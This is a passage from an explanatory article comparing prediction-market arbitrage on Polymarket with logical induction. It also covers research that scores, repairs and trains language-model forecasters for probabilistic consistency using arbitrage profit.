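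Across all their data, Gebele and colleagues attribute $1.086 million of profit to the converter and $32,283 to buying a full set of shares and holding it until the event ended. The converter has also attracted competition, and the median profit per conversion fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to about 8 cents in early 2026.

Polymarket's converter resembles Budgeter, a part of the logical induction algorithm. Once the deductive process has published that exactly one of three sentences is true, Budgeter counts a full set of shares as $1, even if none of the three ever resolves, so the trader can risk that dollar on other bets. The converter similarly lets traders use the guaranteed value of NO shares before the event ends, so NO shares are the better comparison with a logical inductor. Cheap YES shares tie up money until the event ends, much like the slow bets that weaken the bounds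 on speed.

The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because cheap YES shares and cheap NO shares may differ in other ways, and a gap can close without any arbitrage. Polymarket's traders also have to find enough money and someone willing to sell, while a logical inductor always trades at its listed prices. Every Polymarket question closes after a limited time, so the data can show how quickly traders enforce a known link but can't test a theorem about infinitely many days.

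### Forecasting programs scored by arbitrage

We can also treat a single forecaster's probabilities as prices and ask how much an arbitrageur could make from them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, did this for eight language models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. They asked the models logically related questions and calculated the largest profit that an arbitrageur could be sure of making under Hanson's rule. If a model gives probability p to a claim and q to its negation, the sure profit is

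−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the profit is about 1 cent, and Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 1 cent or more as a failure. For p = 0.89 and q = 0.01, the probabilities are also off by 0.1 in total, but the profit is 5.7 cents. An error of the same size yields more profit near 0 and 1 because it is a larger error in the odds.

They then compared these profits with the average squared error of each model's forecasts on questions that had since resolved. A positive correlation in the table means that models with less consistent answers tended to make larger errors. The failure rates are for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, on questions from forecasting sites.

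| Check | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions | Failures by o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" and "not A" add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% |
| If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% |
| "A or B" fits the probabilities of A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% |
| "A and B" equals A times "B given A" | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | – |

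Consistency with conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well. The simplest check, negation, predicted it on one set of questions but not on the other, perhaps partly because some checks are easy to pass without any information about the questions. For example, a program that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check perfectly.

More capable models may also simply be better at both tasks. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with their forecasting errors at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for all ten checks combined. With so few models, chance could explain some of the differences between individual checks.

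### Repairing one kind of inconsistency

Paleka and colleagues used a program called ArbitrageForecaster to test whether making a forecaster more consistent would make it more accurate, which we can't learn from correlations. The program asks gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a question and some logically related ones, finds the consistent probabilities that an arbitrageur would trade towards, and returns the corrected answer to the original question. It can repeat the process, starting from its corrected answers.

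The repairs made the answers more consistent on the checks the program targeted, especially negation. The program could also repair negation and paraphrase (giving a reworded question the same probability) at the same time. But the repairs did not reliably make the answers more consistent on other checks, or more accurate.

This is compatible with the basketball results because Kroer and colleagues averaged over all the linked quantities, while ArbitrageForecaster returns an answer to only one question. Suppose a model gives 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation, and the repair changes these to about 45% and 55%. If the claim is true, the logarithmic score for the claim gets worse by 0.107 and the score for its negation improves by 0.117. The total improves by 0.01, as it also does if the claim is false. Removing arbitrage thus guarantees a small gain over the linked questions together,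 but the answer to a single question can get worse.

These tests also lack a logical inductor's learning process, in which traders trade every day and those that were right gain influence over later prices. ArbitrageForecaster corrects each answer separately and leaves the model unchanged, so the model can make the same mistake on the next question.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) comes closer by using the arbitrageur's profit to train the model. Its first experiment found that, in models with three billion or more parameters, logical bets on answers in a single format did not provide a rich enough training signal. The next experiment therefore added bets on whether a model gives the same probability when asked in two different formats. It trained two versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using the same examples and the same amount of computation. One was trained only to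 answer factual yes-or-no questions correctly. The other's training also included a penalty equal to the profit that the best possible arbitrageur could make by betting on mismatches between a claim and its negation and between the two formats.

This design can test whether a penalty for arbitrage changes a model's answers beyond what training on known facts achieves. But the researchers chose the links, as Kroer and colleagues did, and the arbitrageur calculates its best bet exactly, so the experiment can't test whether traders would discover links by themselves.
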